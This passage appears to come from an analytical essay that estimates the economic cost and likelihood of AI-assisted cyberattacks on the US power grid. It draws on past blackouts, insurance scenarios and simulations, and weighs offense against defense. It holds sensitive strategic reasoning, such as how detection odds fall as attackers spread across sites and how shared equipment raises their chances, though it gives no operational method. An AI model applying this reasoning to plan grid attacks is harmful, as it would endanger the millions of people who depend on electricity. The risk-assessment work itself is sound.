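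The 2015 attack in Ukraine allows a rough check of GovAI's figure. Customers there lost at most 1.35 million customer-hours of electricity, while 100 million people without power for 168 hours would lose 16.8 billion person-hours. The second number is about 12,400 times the first, but a customer is usually a household or a business. If each Ukrainian customer stood for 2.5 people, the ratio would fall to about 5,000. Many of them got power back in well under six hours, which raises the ratio again, so the figure looks about right.

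The dollar figure is also plausible, at about $6 per person per hour, or $143 per day. *Quantifying Improbability* (Lee, Moskowitz and Pinelis, 2018) cites an estimate that the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and Canada affected about 50 million people and cost about $7 billion. That is about $140 per person, and most of them had power back within two days. Adjusting for inflation would raise the 2003 figure considerably, so GovAI's estimate may be a little low.

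The cost per day would probably change over a week. Hospitals and phone networks would run short of generator fuel, but factories could make up some of their lost production later. The damage would also depend on how the public reacted. *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) cites an estimate that civil unrest caused up to 80 percent of the economic damage from New York's 25-hour blackout in 1977. A 1965 blackout under similar conditions led to no unrest.

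### The Lloyd's scenario

In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's of London and researchers at the University of Cambridge imagined hackers cutting power to 93 million people across 15 states and Washington, D.C. They estimated the total impact on the US economy at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version, as Insurance Journal reported. Lee and colleagues estimate $60 billion to $200 billion for the same scenario, apparently because they leave out knock-on effects in later years. Their range is much closer to GovAI's figure for a blackout of similar size.

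Johansmeyer, who used to run a database of insured catastrophe losses, thinks the Lloyd's figures are badly out of line with history. In the scenario, less than twice as many people lose power as in the 2003 blackout, but the economic loss is more than 24 times as large. He also notes that no cyber incident has cost more than $40 billion.

His comparison leaves out how long people were without power, and Lloyd's imagined an outage that lasted weeks in some places. But duration alone doesn't easily explain the difference, because at the same cost per person per hour, the average outage in Lloyd's scenario would have to last about 13 times as long as in 2003.

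It is also unclear why the blackout would last so long. The attackers in the scenario damage 50 generators, about a tenth of the region's generating capacity. The resulting cascade shuts down much of the rest, but most of that equipment is undamaged, and operators could restart it as they did after the 2003 blackout. They might hesitate if they didn't know what had damaged the generators or whether the attackers were still in the network. Colonial Pipeline stayed shut for five days, even though there was no public evidence that anyone had reached its controls. Whether an outage lasted weeks would depend heavily on how cautious operators and officials were, which is hard to predict.

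Andrew Faulhaber's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* (CSIS, 2026) describes a broader scenario, a 2030 attack that disrupts electricity, banking, phones and flights at once, but gives no damage figure or probability. Faulhaber suggests that AI could put such attacks within reach of terrorist groups or even individuals, but says little about how they would carry them out. The article is more useful on the response. CISA is supposed to coordinate the government's reaction but has no clear power to direct other agencies, and Faulhaber wants a physical operations center because digital communications might be unreliable. If each hour of a blackout cost 100 million people about $6 each, restoring power one day sooner would save more than $14 billion.

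### How likely is success?

Lloyd's called its scenario improbable but didn't estimate its probability. Lee and colleagues, at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, tried to do so. They simulated attackers targeting large power plants, with the same chance of compromising each one. At a compromised plant, each generator had a five-in-seven chance of being damaged. The attackers reached their goal if 50 or fewer damaged generators added up to enough capacity. The researchers ran each version of the simulation 500,000 times.

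| Chance of compromising each plant | Chance of reaching the goal | Same, with the 20 largest plants fully protected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.05% | Almost zero |
| 10% | 7% | 0.1% |
| 20% | About 60% | 7% |
| 40% | 98.5% | 55% |

The chance that the whole attack succeeds rises much faster than the chance of success at each plant. An AI that doubled the attackers' success rate at each plant, from 10 to 20 percent, would make the whole attack more than eight times as likely to work. Lowering the success rate at each plant also sharply reduces the overall chance, so defenders could make a successful attack very unlikely without making every plant secure.

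The table doesn't show how likely the attack is in reality, because nobody knows which row to use. Tests of AI agents can't settle this, because the agents started with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. The simulation also favors the attackers by ignoring the risk of being caught, and it assumes that losing a tenth of the region's capacity would start a cascade.

The cascade is difficult to model. Carnegie Mellon University researchers say that studies often use outdated or artificial grids and represent reserves and load shedding in different ways, which leads to conflicting results. Some of the model grids would not meet the N-1 rule that real operators follow, which makes them too fragile. But most studies also assume normal conditions, while a real attacker might wait for a heat wave. In 2019, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* found that federal assessments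 were too limited to establish how large an outage a cyberattack could cause.

### Why many targets are harder than one

GovAI considered two ways to cause the $100 billion blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical grid equipment, or they could trigger a cascading blackout and then keep the power from coming back. Attackers seemed to be limited by their capacity to combine many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. Neither route had a single technical obstacle that, once overcome, would make the rest easy.

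Attacking many utilities at once takes organization as much as hacking. Different utilities have different equipment, and an attacker needs people who understand each kind. The attacker also has to keep access to each system, possibly for months, until the attack begins. The systems then have to be hit at about the same time, since operators who notice the first failures can start disconnecting the rest. Knake, in *Cyberattack on the US power grid* (2017), similarly expected a major attack to take months of planning, significant resources and a team with a broad range of expertise.

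The difficulty grows quickly with the number of sites. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each attempt to get into a site has a 30 percent chance of success and a 2 percent chance of being detected. An attacker would need three or four attempts on average to get into one site, and would have about a 93 percent chance of staying undetected. Getting into 50 sites would take about 167 attempts, and the chance of staying undetected would fall to about 3 percent.

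This calculation treats every attempt as independent, which is unrealistic. Many utilities buy the same equipment or hire the same contractors, so a method that works at one site may work at 20 others. Lee and colleagues warn that if every control room were set up the same way, one successful method could raise the attackers' success rate to nearly 100 percent.

Detection isn't independent either. Suppose there is an even chance that the attackers' method is invisible to every utility's monitoring, and that otherwise monitoring catches it 4 percent of the time. The average chance of detection is still 2 percent per attempt, but the attackers now have about a 50 percent chance of staying unnoticed through all 167 attempts.

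On the other hand, one alert utility can protect the others by warning them, provided its staff recognize what they have found. Staff at the Polish heat-and-power plant initially blamed a contractor. The 3 percent figure could therefore be far too low for attackers who exploit a shared weakness and avoid notice, but it is a better guide for those who have to break into each site separately.

### Could AI agents do the coordinating?

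AI agents might remove the main constraint on cyberattacks if that constraint is a shortage of skilled people. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, published by the research organization RAND, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that a shortage of experts is the main reason cyberattacks have stayed small and that AI will ease it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) also treats skilled labor as the main limit on the number of attacks and describes that limit as "dissolving".

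Some experimental evidence supports this. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI available in April 2026 made hacking skills accessible to many more people than the language models of 2025 had. In RAND's earlier study, people with AI help had shown no statistically significant improvement. Stronger models have been released since April.

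In the invented example, a thousand agents could make the 167 attempts in a day instead of a year, but each attempt would still carry a 2 percent risk of detection. Better agents would help more than extra ones. If they succeeded 60 percent of the time, they would need only about 83 attempts, and their chance of staying unnoticed would rise to about 19 percent. If they also cut the risk of detection to 0.5 percent per attempt, that chance would rise to about 66 percent.

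Speed could also matter because detection helps defenders only if they can respond before the attack is over. A utility that discovers an intruder on Friday and warns other utilities on Monday would be too late if the AI agents finished the attack over the weekend. But an attack that fast would leave the agents little time to learn how each site works, and many simultaneous intrusions might look suspicious even if each one alone did not.

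AI might also reduce the need for central coordination in an attack. In 2026 researchers built an AI-powered worm, a program that spreads by itself, and tested it in an isolated virtual network. Scientific American reported that the worm could learn and did not depend on a single weakness, whereas earlier worms could only follow their designer's instructions. Such a worm could in principle handle differences between utilities that would have stopped an older one. But a large blackout requires the right equipment to fail at the right time, and a worm that spreads unpredictably is poorly suited to that.

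Sulmeyer says attackers have also struggled to predict the effects of their operations, and he does not expect AI to change all their difficulties equally. For a grid, predicting the effects may be harder than breaking in, because AI agents can do much of the work of breaking in, but nobody can rehearse a collapse of the eastern US grid on the real grid.

### Smaller attacks and the limits of deterrence

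GovAI considers $10 billion attacks qualitatively easier than larger ones and a more useful warning threshold for AI companies. If an outage costs about $6 per person per hour, causing $10 billion in damage would still mean blacking out 10 million people for a week or 70 million for a day. That is roughly 500 times the size of the 2015 outage in Ukraine, but the 2003 blackout, which was not caused by an attack, came close to it.

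The choice of threshold matters because companies use such scenarios to decide when a model needs expensive safeguards. GovAI argues that the $100 billion attack is a poor trigger for safeguards against that specific attack, because a model that enabled people with little skill to carry it out would probably also pose more serious risks in other fields. This is a good argument against waiting for a model to reach that level, but it is less reassuring about the grid, since a model could reach the $10 billion threshold much earlier.

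According to GovAI, the most capable states may already be able to carry out the larger attack, but fear of retaliation or escalation makes them reluctant to do so outside an active conflict. It is therefore unclear how better AI would affect the risk from these states. A government that can already black out a region but chooses not to may still hold back if AI makes the attack easier. During a war, states would be less restrained and might attack more often if attacks were easier.

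A state could also choose a more limited attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a scenario in which leading state hackers cut off power to about one million US customers during a geopolitical crisis. They want to do billions of dollars of damage and shake public confidence without making retaliation certain. At GovAI's implied rate, and assuming 2.5 people per customer, a blackout of that size would have to last about a week to cost $2.5 billion. Attackers would have trouble controlling the damage that precisely, and a blackout that spread further than they intended might provoke the retaliation they wanted to avoid.

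Deterrence also works less well against groups with no territory to defend. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) suggests that terrorists and other small groups may be more willing than states to attack infrastructure because they are harder to hold accountable or fear retaliation less. The main protection against these groups has been their lack of ability, so AI that gives them that ability could increase the risk from them more than the risk from states.

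*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that AI-assisted attacks may be harder to trace. Investigators in Poland could not use an AI-written script to identify the attackers, but other evidence pointed strongly to Russia. They were mainly unsure which Russian agency was responsible, and that matters less for retaliation than knowing the country. An attack on hundreds of sites would leave far more evidence than one script, but investigators might need weeks to examine it, and a president might want an answer within hours.

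### Defenders have the models too

Utilities can use the same AI to find their own weaknesses. They can give it accurate network diagrams and current settings, let it search openly, and ask their engineers whether its findings make sense, while an intruder has to steal the diagrams and avoid being noticed.

The government and AI companies have started to help. In 2026 the federal government ordered agencies to make AI security tools easier for local utilities and others to get, S&P Global reported. The American Public Power Association, which represents such utilities, has a program funded by the Department of Energy to assess their office and operational networks. Anthropic offered $100 million in credits for its Mythos model to more than 150 companies and the US government so they could look for flaws before the model's wider release, according to CSIS.

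Finding a flaw often takes less time than repairing it. Many operators are short of staff and money, as Sabin reports, and OT repairs often have to wait for a shutdown. Suppose AI finds a flaw in a turbine controller that the utility can repair only during a yearly shutdown. If the flaw is found at a random time, the utility will wait six months on average to repair it. An attacker with the same model could have a working attack in days. If AI finds ten times as many flaws, the attacker has more to choose from, and the utility still has to wait for the yearly shutdown to repair them.

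The utility can protect the controller during those six months by removing an unnecessary internet connection, changing a default password or putting a firewall in front of it, usually without stopping the turbine. These measures would have blocked many of the attacks on American water utilities in July 2026. They also reduce an attacker's chance of success at each site, a variable that had a large effect in the simulation by Lee and colleagues.

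AI seems likely to help attackers more than defenders where equipment is old, exposed and hard to repair, and to help defenders more where a utility has the staff to act on what it learns. Small utilities may therefore be at a disadvantage. CSIS's *Who Pays?* (2026) predicts that small and foreign firms will suffer the heaviest losses from AI-powered attacks because they have fewer resources for security. A foreign utility may also need another government's permission to use the best models. *Sovereign by necessity?* warns that a country cut off from these models would lose defensive ability while the threat grew.

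The weakest utilities matter less to an attack that causes $100 billion in damage than one would expect from their number. Many are too small to affect the wider grid, and attackers would need to compromise a large share of the important sites. A smaller attack, or a long series of them, could concentrate on the utilities whose defenses had fallen behind.

### Why there is no similar figure for nuclear command or weapons stores

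No comparable public estimate appears to exist for nuclear command or weapons stockpiles. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* collection covers the power grid, computer worms, cybercrime and bioterrorism, but not nuclear command or stockpiles.

Researchers can estimate the damage from a blackout by multiplying the number of people affected by the hours without power, then comparing the result with past outages. They have no similar measure for an attack on nuclear command, because an hour of lost communications might do no harm in peacetime but contribute to a war during a crisis. The damage would depend mostly on what a few leaders believed and decided, and past cases don't show how often a false warning would lead to a launch. Researchers could estimate the harm from a nuclear explosion, but they would have to guess how likely a cyberattack was to cause one, and the assessments that might inform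 that guess are secret.

For weapons stores, market price is a poor measure of damage, because the harm a stolen missile could do depends on who gets it and whether they can use it. If hackers only corrupted the inventory records, the resulting delays would do more harm at the start of a war than in an ordinary month.
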